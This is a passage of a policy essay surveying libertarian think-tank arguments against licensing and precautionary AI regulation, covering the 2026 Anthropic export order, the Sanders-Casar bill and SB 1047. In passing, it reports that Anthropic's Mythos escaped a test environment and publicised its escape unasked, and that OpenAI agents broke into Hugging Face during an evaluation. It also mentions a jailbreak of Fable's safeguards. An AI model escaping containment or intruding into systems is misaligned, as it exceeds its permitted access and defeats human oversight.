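# Libertarian and Market-Oriented Think Tank Leaders Against Precautionary AI Regulation

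## The people, their organisations and the idea of permissionless innovation

In the American debate over artificial intelligence, a small group of policy scholars has led the case for responding to harm after it occurs rather than regulating in advance. They work at four research institutes that favour free markets: the R Street Institute and the Cato Institute in Washington, the Mercatus Center at George Mason University in Virginia, and the Abundance Institute, which promotes emerging technologies. They all start from permissionless innovation, the view that governments should allow new technology by default and restrict it only when someone has shown serious harm. They contrast it with the precautionary principle, the view that governments should restrict a technology until its developers show that it is acceptably safe.

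### The people and their institutes

Adam Thierer supplied most of the theory. *Permissionless Innovation vs the Precautionary Principle*, from the Institute for Policy Innovation, credits him with doing much to popularise the phrase "permissionless innovation", though he did not coin it. According to the speaker biographies of the Federalist Society, a conservative lawyers' association, he worked at Cato and the Heritage Foundation, ran a technology think tank called the Progress and Freedom Foundation, and spent 12 years at Mercatus before moving to R Street.

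Neil Chilson, a lawyer and computer scientist, joined the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, in 2014 and became its chief technologist. He then worked at Stand Together, a philanthropic network, and at the Center for Growth and Opportunity, and now heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute. His witness biography for a 2025 House hearing, *About Neil*, gives his aim as a "policy and cultural environment" in which new technologies can thrive. He and Thierer sometimes write together. The R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* (2026) reports that in June 2026 they warned of an "escalation of government intervention" against the AI company Anthropic, and said the warning held even for people who disliked Anthropic's own approach to regulation.

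Jennifer Huddleston, a senior fellow who also teaches law at George Mason, is Cato's main voice on AI. Her profile at Silicon Flatirons, a technology-policy centre in Colorado, lists antitrust, online speech and data privacy among her fields, and she tends to treat AI disputes as continuations of older disputes in those fields. Her colleague Juan Londoño covers AI legislation in Congress.

Mercatus had to find new people after Thierer left. Dean Ball was a research fellow there in 2024, while he was a prominent critic of California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. Ben Brophy, a Mercatus vice president, named only one AI scholar, Ryan Hauser, when he set out the centre's plans in *What's Next for Mercatus in 2026* (2026). Brophy promised research in favour of "post-hoc accountability over prior restraint" and against "premature licensing regimes". Prior restraint is a term from free-speech law for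 a government ban on speech before it is made; Brophy extends it to rules that bind a developer before a product has hurt anybody. Licensing means a developer must get government permission before training or releasing a model.

People who distrust institutes of this kind usually point to their funding. The industrialist Charles Koch co-founded Cato, has long given to Mercatus and built the Stand Together network. Technology companies also stand to gain from lighter rules, so it is easy to infer that donors' interests shape the argument. Thierer (2016) anticipated this in *Permissionless Innovation*, the book that gave the group its vocabulary. He denied that the idea is about "protecting corporate profits" or helping any particular industry, and based it on what consumers and citizens gain from open experiment. His denial settles little, but he has also opposed AI companies' own leaders.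 When Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested that the world probably needed a global AI regulator, Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, called such proposals unwise and unlikely to work. Because plenty of other firms would also prefer to have no regulator, this is weak evidence of independence, and the argument has to be judged on its merits.

### Who must prove what

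Thierer begins with what he calls the permission question, which is whether inventors must get officials' approval before they develop and deploy something new. Under the precautionary principle, the inventor has to prove that the product will do no harm. Thierer would move the burden to whoever wants the restriction, and would require them to show by a rigorous comparison of benefits and costs why experimentation should stop. Evidence about a new technology is nearly always thin, and when it is, whoever carries the burden of proof loses, so the choice of default decides a great many cases before anyone has looked at the details.

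Thierer argues that the default should favour the inventor partly because safety comes from trial and error. He draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who warned in 1988 against "trial without error". If people may try only what they already know will turn out well, they can try nothing new, and they stay exposed to existing hazards, including those that an invention would have reduced. Failures also teach designers what to fix. In *Beyond Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer told Reason that planes, trains and cars were all dangerous at first and that a strict precautionary rule would have banned them all. He credits their later safety to constant trial and error.

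Aviation is an awkward example, though, because trial and error made flying safer alongside approval in advance. The United States has certified aircraft designs since the 1920s, and certifiers have changed their requirements in response to crash investigations. The history therefore cannot show that approval was unnecessary.

The other reason is that nobody sees the benefits a rule prevents. Thierer borrows here from Frédéric Bastiat, the nineteenth-century French economist, who distinguished the visible first effects of a policy from the later effects that people miss. People hurt by a bad product can complain, sue and appear on the news, but people who would have benefited from a product that a rule prevented don't know what they missed. An official who answers only to visible victims will therefore restrict too much, even with the best intentions. Apart from the internet, Thierer's usual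 example is the slow approval of drugs and medical devices. The argument establishes that forgone benefits exist and that politics will tend to undercount them. It doesn't show how large they are in a given case, and a loss that nobody can observe is easy to exaggerate as well as to ignore.

### The internet as evidence

To put a size on the unseen, Thierer turns to the internet of the 1990s. In 1982 a handbook at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned students that sending commercial email over ARPAnet, the government network from which the internet grew, was "both anti-social and illegal". Officials opened the network to business in the early 1990s, and online commerce took off. Congress and the Clinton administration then confirmed the hands-off approach in a series of measures:

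- The Telecommunications Act of 1996 avoided regulating the internet as broadcasting and telephones had been, and its Section 230 shielded online services from liability for what their users post.
- The administration's *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* (1997) declared that the private sector should lead.
- The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 blocked discriminatory taxes on the internet.

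Europe instead adopted a restrictive data-protection directive in 1995. Thierer reports that by the mid-2010s, 11 of the world's 15 most valuable internet companies were American and none was European. Apple, Google and Facebook were each worth more than all of Europe's billion-dollar technology start-ups combined.

The before-and-after comparison within the United States is the stronger half of the evidence for policy's effect. A ban on commercial use did suppress commercial use, and almost nobody foresaw what would follow once it was lifted. But it was a flat ban, so its removal is weak evidence about the effect of narrower safety rules. Other changes in those years may also have contributed. Home computers became cheap, and the World Wide Web arrived from a publicly funded physics laboratory in Geneva.

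The comparison with Europe is weaker. Thierer himself writes that attitudes to risk and failure explain both why European policy differed and why American firms grew faster. If so, culture shaped both the rules and the results, and the gap between the two continents can't be treated as the effect of the rules. He also prints a 2014 ranking of the ten most innovative companies, nine of them American. Six of the nine (Apple, Microsoft, IBM, General Electric, 3M and Procter & Gamble) were in business long before the 1990s, so the policies of that decade can't explain why they are American. Language, venture capital and the size of the home market also differed, and two cases are too few to separate the effects of these factors.

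The internet precedent still has some value. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, are critics of Thierer's position, but in *Radical Optionality* (2026) they judge that the hands-off internet policy has aged better than the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which tried to anticipate the future of home taping and was mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. That supports a modest lesson about how badly legislators predict technology. Huddleston draws the same lesson in *Is There a Federal AI Framework?* (2026), arguing that presuming to know where AI is headed in 2026 is like presuming to know in 1996 where the internet was headed.

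Section 230 raises another difficulty, which these writers seldom discuss. They usually say that after-the-fact rules, such as liability, fraud law and recalls, will deal with whatever goes wrong. Yet Thierer credits much of the internet's success to Section 230, which shielded online services from liability. Online services in the 1990s needed little advance approval and also faced reduced liability, so the period doesn't show how well liability works as a substitute for approval, which is what these writers propose for AI.

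### What the group would accept

Thierer insists that permissionless innovation is "not an absolutist position". For connected household devices, a typical case in the 2016 book, he relies on privacy lawsuits, product defect claims, existing federal safety rules and the FTC's power to police unfair and deceptive practices. He reserves advance restrictions for harms that are highly probable, physical, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, and gives uranium and bazookas as examples. In the 2023 study he added that pervasive police use of facial recognition may need precautionary rules, and he conceded that "some degree" of such regulation may be necessary for autonomous weapons.

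Huddleston's version is more of a working agenda. She set out four principles in 2023 and restated them in June 2026:

1. Check whether existing regulation already covers the concern.
2. Prevent a patchwork, these writers' word for many differing state AI laws that apply to the same national product.
3. Improve AI literacy and education, as the answer to worries about jobs and misinformation.
4. Consider safeguards for the government's own use of data and AI, to protect civil rights and liberties.

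None of the four puts a new duty on developers. The second restrains the states and the fourth restrains government agencies. Huddleston accepts that specific problems such as cybersecurity may call for targeted rules, as long as entrepreneurs remain free to use the general technology. By November 2026, with a new Congress keen to regulate and a president likely to veto heavy regulation, Londoño (2026) was recommending "light-touch regulation that addresses core concerns" in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*. Thierer goes further and has proposed a learning-period moratorium, a fixed time during which governments would pass no new AI-specific rules.

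### Errors that nobody can undo

Trial and error works only if people survive the error and can learn from it. For this reason, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that our approach to existential risks, those that threaten the survival of humanity, "cannot be one of trial-and-error". If an advanced AI system could cause a disaster on that scale, lawsuits and recalls would come too late.

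Thierer quotes Bostrom's line in the 2023 study and does not really dispute it, but he argues that it does not make precaution the right default. Bostrom admits that halting technological development would require inventive activity to all but end everywhere. Thierer thinks that would itself be a catastrophe, since new technology also reduces old dangers. He also argues that rival powers will not agree to stop, and that enforcement would require mass surveillance and might provoke conflict between states. He recommends constant communication between governments, professional bodies and developers, backed by informal norms, instead of a global regulator. In a 2023 summary of a panel discussion, in *Articles by Adam Thierer*, he wrote that policymakers were about to swap a hypothetical existential risk from powerful AI for "a very real existential risk", authoritarian control over computing.

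These are serious objections to a worldwide halt, but they have less force against Bostrom's actual proposal, which was to slow the most dangerous technologies and speed up the protective ones. Thierer argues that this would be impractical for AI. Uranium is scarce and traceable, he says, whereas AI depends on code and widely available computing power, and people can do AI research at home on consumer hardware. In September 2026 he and Nicholas Thielman attacked a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause AI development, create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. In the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), they object to the remedy, which they call an unprecedented expansion of government power over technology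 and speech. They also cite a projected $10.3 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032. Finished models may still spread as freely as any other code, but construction on that scale is hard to hide, so the training of a new frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, looks much easier to monitor than the 2023 study suggested.

Some conservatives have a related worry that regulation will come too late. In *Trusting the market on AI isn't conservative. It's dangerous* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argues that late regulation of social media left entrenched market power and nearly irreversible harms. He points out that Anthropic's Mythos model has already escaped a closed test environment and, without being asked, posted on public websites details of how it escaped.

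Winter and Bullock make the timing argument most carefully. They reject a strict precautionary principle, and they doubt that restricting AI in democracies would lower the long-run chance of catastrophe, because authoritarian states would carry on. Their first objection to Thierer, that nobody would leave nuclear weapons to the market, fails because he would restrict uranium too. Their objection about lead time is sound. Hiring scarce experts, arranging secure testing and drafting flexible legal powers takes years, so a government that starts only when the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late to respond proportionately. Thierer would allow precaution only when a harm is immediate and highly probable, and by then there may be no time to prepare.

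They therefore want governments to build the capacity to regulate now, through whistleblower protections, reporting requirements and better hiring, but to hold off using it. They expect these measures to cost developers almost nothing. A libertarian would object that officials who have this capacity will be tempted to use it. Bullock (2026) acknowledges the problem in a shorter essay, writing that the approach may look like handing the government a hammer and promising that agencies "will not start hallucinating nails", and that he cannot rule out abuse.

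## The case against licensing AI models

Licensing would reverse Thierer's default by requiring developers to satisfy an official before releasing a model. The idea entered mainstream American politics on May 16, 2023, when Sam Altman, testifying to a Senate subcommittee, asked Congress for an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. Under his proposal, models would have to pass specific tests before deployment, such as whether they could copy themselves and escape onto the internet, and independent experts would audit the results. According to Reason's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, senators and witnesses suggested two existing agencies as templates: the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new drug before anyone may sell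 it in the United States. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework under which an independent body would license developers of the most sophisticated general-purpose models.

In June 2023, the Federalist Society had already published Thierer and Chilson's response to the hearing, *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*. It begins by pointing out that the federal government has 50 independent commissions and 2.1 million civilian workers, and that agencies such as the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can already recall defective products. The country has never had a regulator for software, computers or any other general-purpose technology.

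Thierer and Chilson argue that a new agency makes sense only if it would have expertise that existing bodies lack. Judging an AI system in a car takes knowledge of transport, and judging one in a music app takes knowledge of music, so putting engineers together in one agency would do little to help them decide which uses to restrict. An agency with authority over every use of AI would regulate the whole economy and become what they call a "shadow legislator". They also predict regulatory capture, in which established firms shape rules to their own advantage. Companies that help write the first rules can favour ones that cost their rivals more. The friendliness between Altman and the senators made Thierer and Chilson suspicious.

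These two arguments are hard to reconcile. Thierer and Chilson say that capture is most likely at agencies that regulate a single industry, yet their complaint about expertise is that an AI agency would regulate every industry. Altman's proposed agency would regulate a single industry, the handful of firms that train frontier models, so the worry about capture applies to it in full. But it would also have a specialty, because testing whether a model can copy itself is the same job whether hospitals or music companies use the model, and a transport regulator has no particular skill at it.

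Thierer and Chilson also argue that, while auditors can check whether accounts add up, they have no correct ranking of privacy, safety and accuracy to check an algorithm against. Developers also update their systems weekly or even daily, so an official approval could be out of date before it arrived. Thierer and Chilson want regulators to assess each use of AI separately, check whether markets, reputation and existing agencies already control its risks, and use those agencies to fill any gaps.

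Open models make licensing harder, as people outside the libertarian camp also argue. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* contrasts AI with the airwaves, which governments can license because they are scarce. Anyone can download an open model, so a licence for the largest systems would not cover many cheaper, "good enough" ones. At best, it would help only until open models caught up.

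### The price of delay

When the idea came back in May 2026, Thierer and Chilson turned to criticizing the FDA's own record in *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026). They apply Thierer's point about unseen benefits to drug officials, who get blamed when a drug hurts people but hardly ever for deaths caused by delay, which the two writers call an "invisible graveyard".

Thierer and Chilson's main example is the beta blocker, now a common treatment for high blood pressure. The FDA first approved one, propranolol, in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, but did not approve it for hypertension and angina until 1978. Thierer and Chilson write that beta-blocker delays caused thousands of deaths a year, and that FDA delays in general cause tens of thousands per decade. They name no study for either figure. The figures are also hard to reconcile, because thousands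 of deaths a year from late beta blockers would add up to tens of thousands in a decade, leaving few for all the other drugs the agency delayed.

Any such estimate depends on guesses about how many patients would have taken the drug and how many of them it would have saved. Once propranolol was on sale, American doctors could legally prescribe it for conditions not on its label, so it was available for at least part of the decade before the later approval. The estimate also has to include harm avoided. Practolol, another beta blocker, went on sale in Britain in 1970, and its maker withdrew it a few years later because it had damaged patients' eyes, blinding some of them. It never reached the American market. The FDA also held back thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere around 1960, and approved it only decades later, for other uses. Neither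 these cases nor the beta-blocker delay can prove whether the FDA's caution prevents more deaths than it causes.

Thierer and Chilson note that a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to get from discovery to registration, while AI models often become outdated in 10 to 15 months. But this compares how long a drug takes to develop and test with how long a model stays current. Most of the 10 to 15 years is spent on research and trials, and the FDA usually reviews a finished application in about a year or less.

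A more careful version of their point holds up, namely that the same delay takes a much larger share of a short-lived product's useful life. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a review takes three months. A model that its maker will replace after a year loses a quarter of its useful life, while a product that sells for 20 years loses just over 1%.

Even so, a quarter overstates the developer's loss. If the replacement also waits three months for review, the older model stays current three months longer and still gets its full year. People do lose something, because they spend three months in every twelve using the previous model when they could have had the new one. The developer loses the quarter only when the replacement comes from a rival that faces no review, such as a foreign one.

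The illustration also leaves out the harm a review is meant to prevent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new model is worth $20 billion a year more to its users than the old one, so a three-month delay costs $5 billion. If the review has a 1% chance of preventing a $1 trillion disaster, it prevents $10 billion of expected harm and is worth the delay. If the chance is 0.1%, it prevents only $1 billion and isn't worth it. Thierer and Chilson are right that a safety evaluation must count delayed benefits. But the result depends heavily on the chance of preventing a disaster, which the history of drug approval doesn't help us estimate.

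They have firmer support for the claim that approval favours large firms, which can pay lawyers and survive a delay that would put a start-up out of business. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a report from a group that wants stronger regulation, concedes that the FDA's hurdles reduce competition among drug companies. In August 2026, David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of pursuing regulatory capture. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports Amodei's reply that many of the rules Anthropic has favoured exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget. Exemptions protect a start-up while it is small, but they don't make it cheaper to grow into a rival of Anthropic. Kahn points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite heavy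 regulation. However, opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model, and restaurants don't have to wait months for an inspector to approve a new menu.

The constitutional objection is that AI models are tools for producing speech, so a drug-style approval process looks like a prior restraint. American courts have treated computer code as speech, but that has not always protected it. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed. By the same reasoning, courts might uphold a licence that tested only for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, but they would almost certainly strike down one that judged a model's opinions.

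### What approval gives in return

In the restatement, approval does little but add delay. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written extensively on the FDA, gives a fuller account with Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). Under approval regulation as they define it, a firm must test its product, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may sell it.

The combination changes how firms behave. A regulator usually wants more evidence than a firm would gather for itself, so the firm runs more tests, and it uses the regulator's methods because other results won't earn approval. Most of the cost comes from these tests rather than from the agency's decision. A drug company also has reason to behave well because the same agency will judge its future products.

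AI Now also argues that regulation can produce knowledge. Amy Kapczynski, who advised on its report, has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The FDA also makes companies hand over large amounts of internal documentation, which it reformats for the public. If this is right, part of the 10 to 15 years that Thierer and Chilson criticize the FDA for went into learning whether the drugs worked.

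A libertarian could reply that Congress can order companies to test and publish without giving anyone a veto. The record of drugs already on sale counts against that reply, and it is awkward for writers who would rely on after-the-fact rules. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies. AI Now likewise finds that the agency's power drops significantly once a drug is on the market.

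Yet Carpenter and Ezell don't recommend copying the FDA, and they decline to judge whether approval has been efficient even for medicine. They argue that approval is workable for drugs because of conditions that frontier AI mostly lacks. A drug is a definite molecule from a known firm. Its likely harms, such as liver damage, are familiar enough for statisticians to estimate their probability, and it is hard to develop and sell one in secret. Other companies can modify an AI model after approval until nobody can say whether it is still the same product. Nobody can list everything that might go wrong with it, and it may behave well in tests and differently in use. Thieves could also steal a model before any regulator had examined it. Secrecy is a smaller problem, since data-centre operators may be able to detect frontier training.

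AI Now thinks that FDA-style checks work best for particular applications and may be intractable for the underlying models. Thierer and Chilson made a similar point about expertise in 2023. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology goes further, arguing in remarks reproduced by the advocacy group Encode that many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use models internally. She says barriers to release would do nothing about those risks and would lengthen the time in which the public and independent experts have no access. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, which fits her description.

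### The order of June 12, 2026

Licensing returned to the agenda because of Mythos, an Anthropic model with an unusual ability to find and exploit security holes in software. On May 6, 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said on television that the administration was studying an executive order to put such models through a process and release them to the public "after they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug" (Fortune, 2026). Technology companies and other parts of the White House pushed back, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, then promised to empower innovators, "not bureaucracy". The executive order of June 2 created only a voluntary arrangement. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* reports that the president had scrapped a planned 90-day review window after industry leaders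 objected, and that the final text allowed 30 days and ruled out mandatory licensing.

Ten days later the administration imposed a licence requirement on one company, Anthropic. The company had limited Mythos 5 to selected partners and had just released Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, to the public. On June 12, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

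Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objects that the government's letter gave no details. As far as the company could tell, the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other public models could also do. Anthropic was an interested party. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, finds some factual basis for the government's fear that foreign military intelligence services might use the models, but finds the legal theory novel. The Commerce Department had not previously treated a model itself as controlled technology, and its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had held that remote use of software is not an export. An Anthropic customer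 with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

On June 26 the department let trusted American organisations use Mythos again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. DW reports that Lutnick lifted them after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, adds that the company promised to give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release. The administration had disclaimed licensing at the start of June, but by the end of the month it had something close to a licensing arrangement with one company.

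Thierer and Chilson judged the episode worse than the regime they had warned about, because an FDA is slow but companies can plan around its procedures. In *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?* (2026), they likened the order to the FDA suddenly telling everyone to stop drinking milk and refusing to explain. They expected AI companies to hold back new models for fear of the same treatment. Kevin Frazier, writing for the Cato Institute the next day, complained that Anthropic had no way of knowing the rule in advance. He also doubted that export law applies to AI models, and added that if dangerous cyber abilities were the reason, other laboratories should have received letters too.

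In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) argued that a vetting system created by Congress would require officials to publish their reasons and allow appeals. Anthropic instead had to negotiate in private, and the public still does not know what made Fable too dangerous or what made it safe again. He argued that companies can now expect retaliation if they refuse the voluntary tests, so the White House has built "a licensing system in disguise".

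His comparison also weakens the case against an FDA for AI. He warns that the FDA can impose extra reviews for political reasons, but a few paragraphs later he says that its established process guarantees due process. Written standards, hearings and appeals are part of what makes approval slow. Anyone who treats them as red tape when opposing a licence, and as legal protection when opposing the June order, should explain how much procedure is enough. Thierer and Chilson have a similar problem, because in May they endorsed "rapid response to concrete threats", which is roughly how the administration could describe what it did in June.

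They now asked Congress for a "balanced statutory framework for frontier model safety", with clear standards, transparent procedures and civilian control. This was a notable request from defenders of permissionless innovation, but they did not say whether officials should ever be able to block a release. Anthropic said in its statement that officials should have that power, through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". Thierer and Chilson suspected that the company would use the affair to press for FDA-style licensing. A middle course would let developers release a model unless the government proves it dangerous under published standards. That would keep the burden of proof on the government, where Thierer wants it, though officials would need access to the model early enough to make their case.

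### A ban and a speed limit

The bill that Senator Sanders and Representative Casar unveiled on September 23, 2026 goes further than licensing. It would ban artificial superintelligence outright and pause the development of advanced systems, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Writing for the R Street Institute, Thierer and Thielman criticize the bill's penalties and its new department, and accuse Sanders of contradicting himself. Over the summer he had proposed that the public own half of the leading AI companies, and that a sovereign wealth fund use AI's returns to improve people's lives. They argue that a pause would shrink those returns, and suggest that his true purpose may be control over the technology and the firms.

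The contradiction is only partial. Companies could keep selling their existing models during a pause, and Kahn reports that Anthropic alone was earning revenue at a rate of $65 billion a year in August. Someone who thinks AI is both lucrative and dangerous can also consistently want to share its profits and slow it down. The charge would be stronger if the bill covered models already on sale. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that it does, because the sponsors themselves describe AI now in use as having the traits the bill would ban.

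Amodei's proposals are harder to dismiss as radical because he heads Anthropic, a leading AI company. In September he called for slower development and offered a three-part plan for regulating the industry, which Altman and Elon Musk received favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares some of the libertarians' suspicion, noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. But Karpf concludes that outsiders should regulate the industry.

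On November 30 Amodei followed with five principles for legislation. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait and delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. In his essay, Amodei also asks for a government power to block risky training, and the group's objections to licensing apply directly to that power.

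Thierer and his colleagues do not appear to have published a direct reply to either essay. Thierer had addressed the question of pace in August, after employees of several AI companies called for more oversight. He and two other policy scholars discussed whether existing law and liability could deal with AI's harms without broad government authority over releases, and considered the concern that heavy regulation before release would weaken the United States against China. R Street Institute's *AI Governance and Open Models* (2026) summarises their discussion.

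Several of the group's usual arguments have little force against the waiting period. It limits a company's internal use of a model, and customers could use the model in the meantime, so nobody would go without a useful tool in the way that heart patients may have gone without beta blockers. The government would not block publication of anything either, which weakens the free-speech objection. The rule also targets internal use, where Toner sees many of the worst risks. Regulatory capture is harder to rule out, because although a wait would most hold back the company with the strongest model, it would also slow any rival trying to overtake it. The group's strongest objection here is about China, whose laboratories would not have to observe an American waiting period.

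## The campaign against California's SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in the California legislature on February 7, 2024, and the bill reached the governor's desk later that year. It was milder than licensing because developers would not have needed official approval for their models. They would have assessed the models themselves, put safeguards in place and answered to the state's attorney general if they were careless. Nearly every leading AI company has its headquarters in California or does business there, so the bill would in practice have set a national rule.

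### What the bill required

The version Wiener introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), let developers certify, under penalty of perjury and before training a covered model, that they could "reasonably exclude" the possibility of a hazardous capability. A developer that could not certify this could still train the model, but only with strong security, a means of shutting the model down, a written safety protocol and further tests after training. It also could not train or release the model while an unreasonable risk of catastrophe remained.

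Legislators amended the bill heavily before passing it in late August as *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

| | As introduced, February 2024 | As passed, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | More than 10^26 computing operations in training, or similar performance | More than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, plus very large modifications of such models |
| Harms | Mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting on its own in ways that would be crimes for a person; comparable threats | Much the same list, minus harms from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere |
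| Standard | Exclude hazardous capabilities, or give "reasonable assurance" of safety | Take "reasonable care" |
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division, with the attorney general suing violators | The attorney general, with yearly outside audits from 2026 and a nine-member board to approve regulations |
| Largest fines | 10% of development cost, excluding labour; 30% for repeat violations | 10% of the cost of training compute; 30% for repeat violations; only after harm or an imminent threat |

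The threshold was high for its time. In *California's SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2024) cites estimates that put OpenAI's GPT-4 at about a fifth of the threshold and Google's Gemini Ultra at about half.

Several amendments addressed specific complaints. In April legislators made the first route explicitly optional and protected developers who promptly reported a good-faith error and stopped running the model. Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a supporter of the bill, lists the last round of amendments in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. They removed the Frontier Model Division and the perjury penalty from the bill, and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law. They also exempted anyone who spent less than $10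 million modifying somebody else's model from the bill's duties.

### Can a developer rule out misuse?

Dean Ball, then at Stanford's Hoover Institution, attacked the bill within days of its introduction and moved to Mercatus later that year. In *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, Ball (2024) argued that nobody can list everything a model will be able to do before training it. To show that misuse is hard to rule out even after training, he had GPT-4 write a message asking a water plant's employees to reset their passwords. The model could not tell whether the person requesting the message was the plant's IT director or a hacker. He added that Apple could not promise that a MacBook it had yet to build would never help a criminal, and that developers of open models faced a harder problem because anybody can modify those models and remove their safety features.

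Ball was right about prediction, and legislators largely accepted his point when they amended the bill to require the detailed record of tests before release rather than before training. He was wrong to write that a developer who misjudged a model's safety would be guilty of a felony, because perjury means knowingly swearing to something false. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI Safety Bill* reports that the claim became more exaggerated as it was repeated, until some critics said the state would jail developers for a "thoughtcrime".

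In June, Thierer, Chilson, Chilson's colleague Taylor Barkley and seven others signed a *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024). Nobody from Cato or Mercatus signed it. The letter objects that developers would have to "guarantee" before training that nobody could misuse their models. By then this misdescribed the bill, because the April text let a developer skip the exemption and follow the safety rules instead. Chilson also joined company founders and researchers in signing an *Open Letter* that asked for a veto.

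Its complaint about the cost threshold was stronger. Computing gets cheaper, so if one company trains a model for $120 million and prices then halve, a rival could train an equally capable model for $60 million and escape the law. But this gap existed because legislators had answered an earlier objection, made by Ball in February, that the "similar performance" clause would catch small companies with efficient models. Basing the rule on cost instead spared those companies but missed some dangerous models, and the bill's opponents objected to each version in turn.

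Rinehart worried about the word "reasonable". He quotes an online commenter who applied a standard test of negligence, under which a defendant should take a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of the accident it would prevent multiplied by the loss. By the commenter's calculation, a 10% chance of losing the $100 trillion world economy would make any precaution costing up to $10 trillion mandatory. The calculation misuses the test by treating each precaution as if it removed the entire risk. On the same figures, a precaution that lowered the chance of disaster by one in a million would be worth $100 million. That is still a lot of money, and nobody can measure such a small change in the risk, so Rinehart's worry remains partly justified. The final bill directed courts to compare a developer's safety work with its competitors', which would have given judges a more concrete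 basis for their decisions.

### Open models

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had just finished two years at OpenAI, thought the critics were misdescribing the bill. His *In Support of SB 1047* says the bill does "remarkably little" beyond requiring a safety plan, protecting whistleblowers and confirming that victims of a careless company could sue. (The final text gave the power to sue to the attorney general.) He also argued that anyone who finds the idea of serious harm from AI ridiculous should not mind a liability rule that applies only when such harm occurs. That argument works for the fines but not for the audits and published protocols, which would have cost money every year even if nothing went wrong.

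Nick Moran, a reader of his blog, raised the most important problem for open models. The bill made the original developer responsible for many modified copies of its model, including copies that other people had combined with their own software, however much those people spent. Moran could not see how anyone could test for all of that if they published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The final text excused a developer whose model had not materially contributed to the harm, but this would help only in court, after the harm had occurred.

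Aaronson did not deny that the bill could stop some open releases. He imagined a company whose tests show that its model could help an amateur start a pandemic. The company trains the model to refuse such requests and publishes the weights, and somebody else removes the refusals with a day of computing. Aaronson compared the company's conduct to reckless endangerment and said the rule was meant to prevent such a release. So he and Ball agreed more than it seemed about how the bill would affect a sufficiently dangerous open model. Ball assumed that open models make the world safer on balance, while Aaronson was thinking of one that would not.

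### Rules for models or rules for uses

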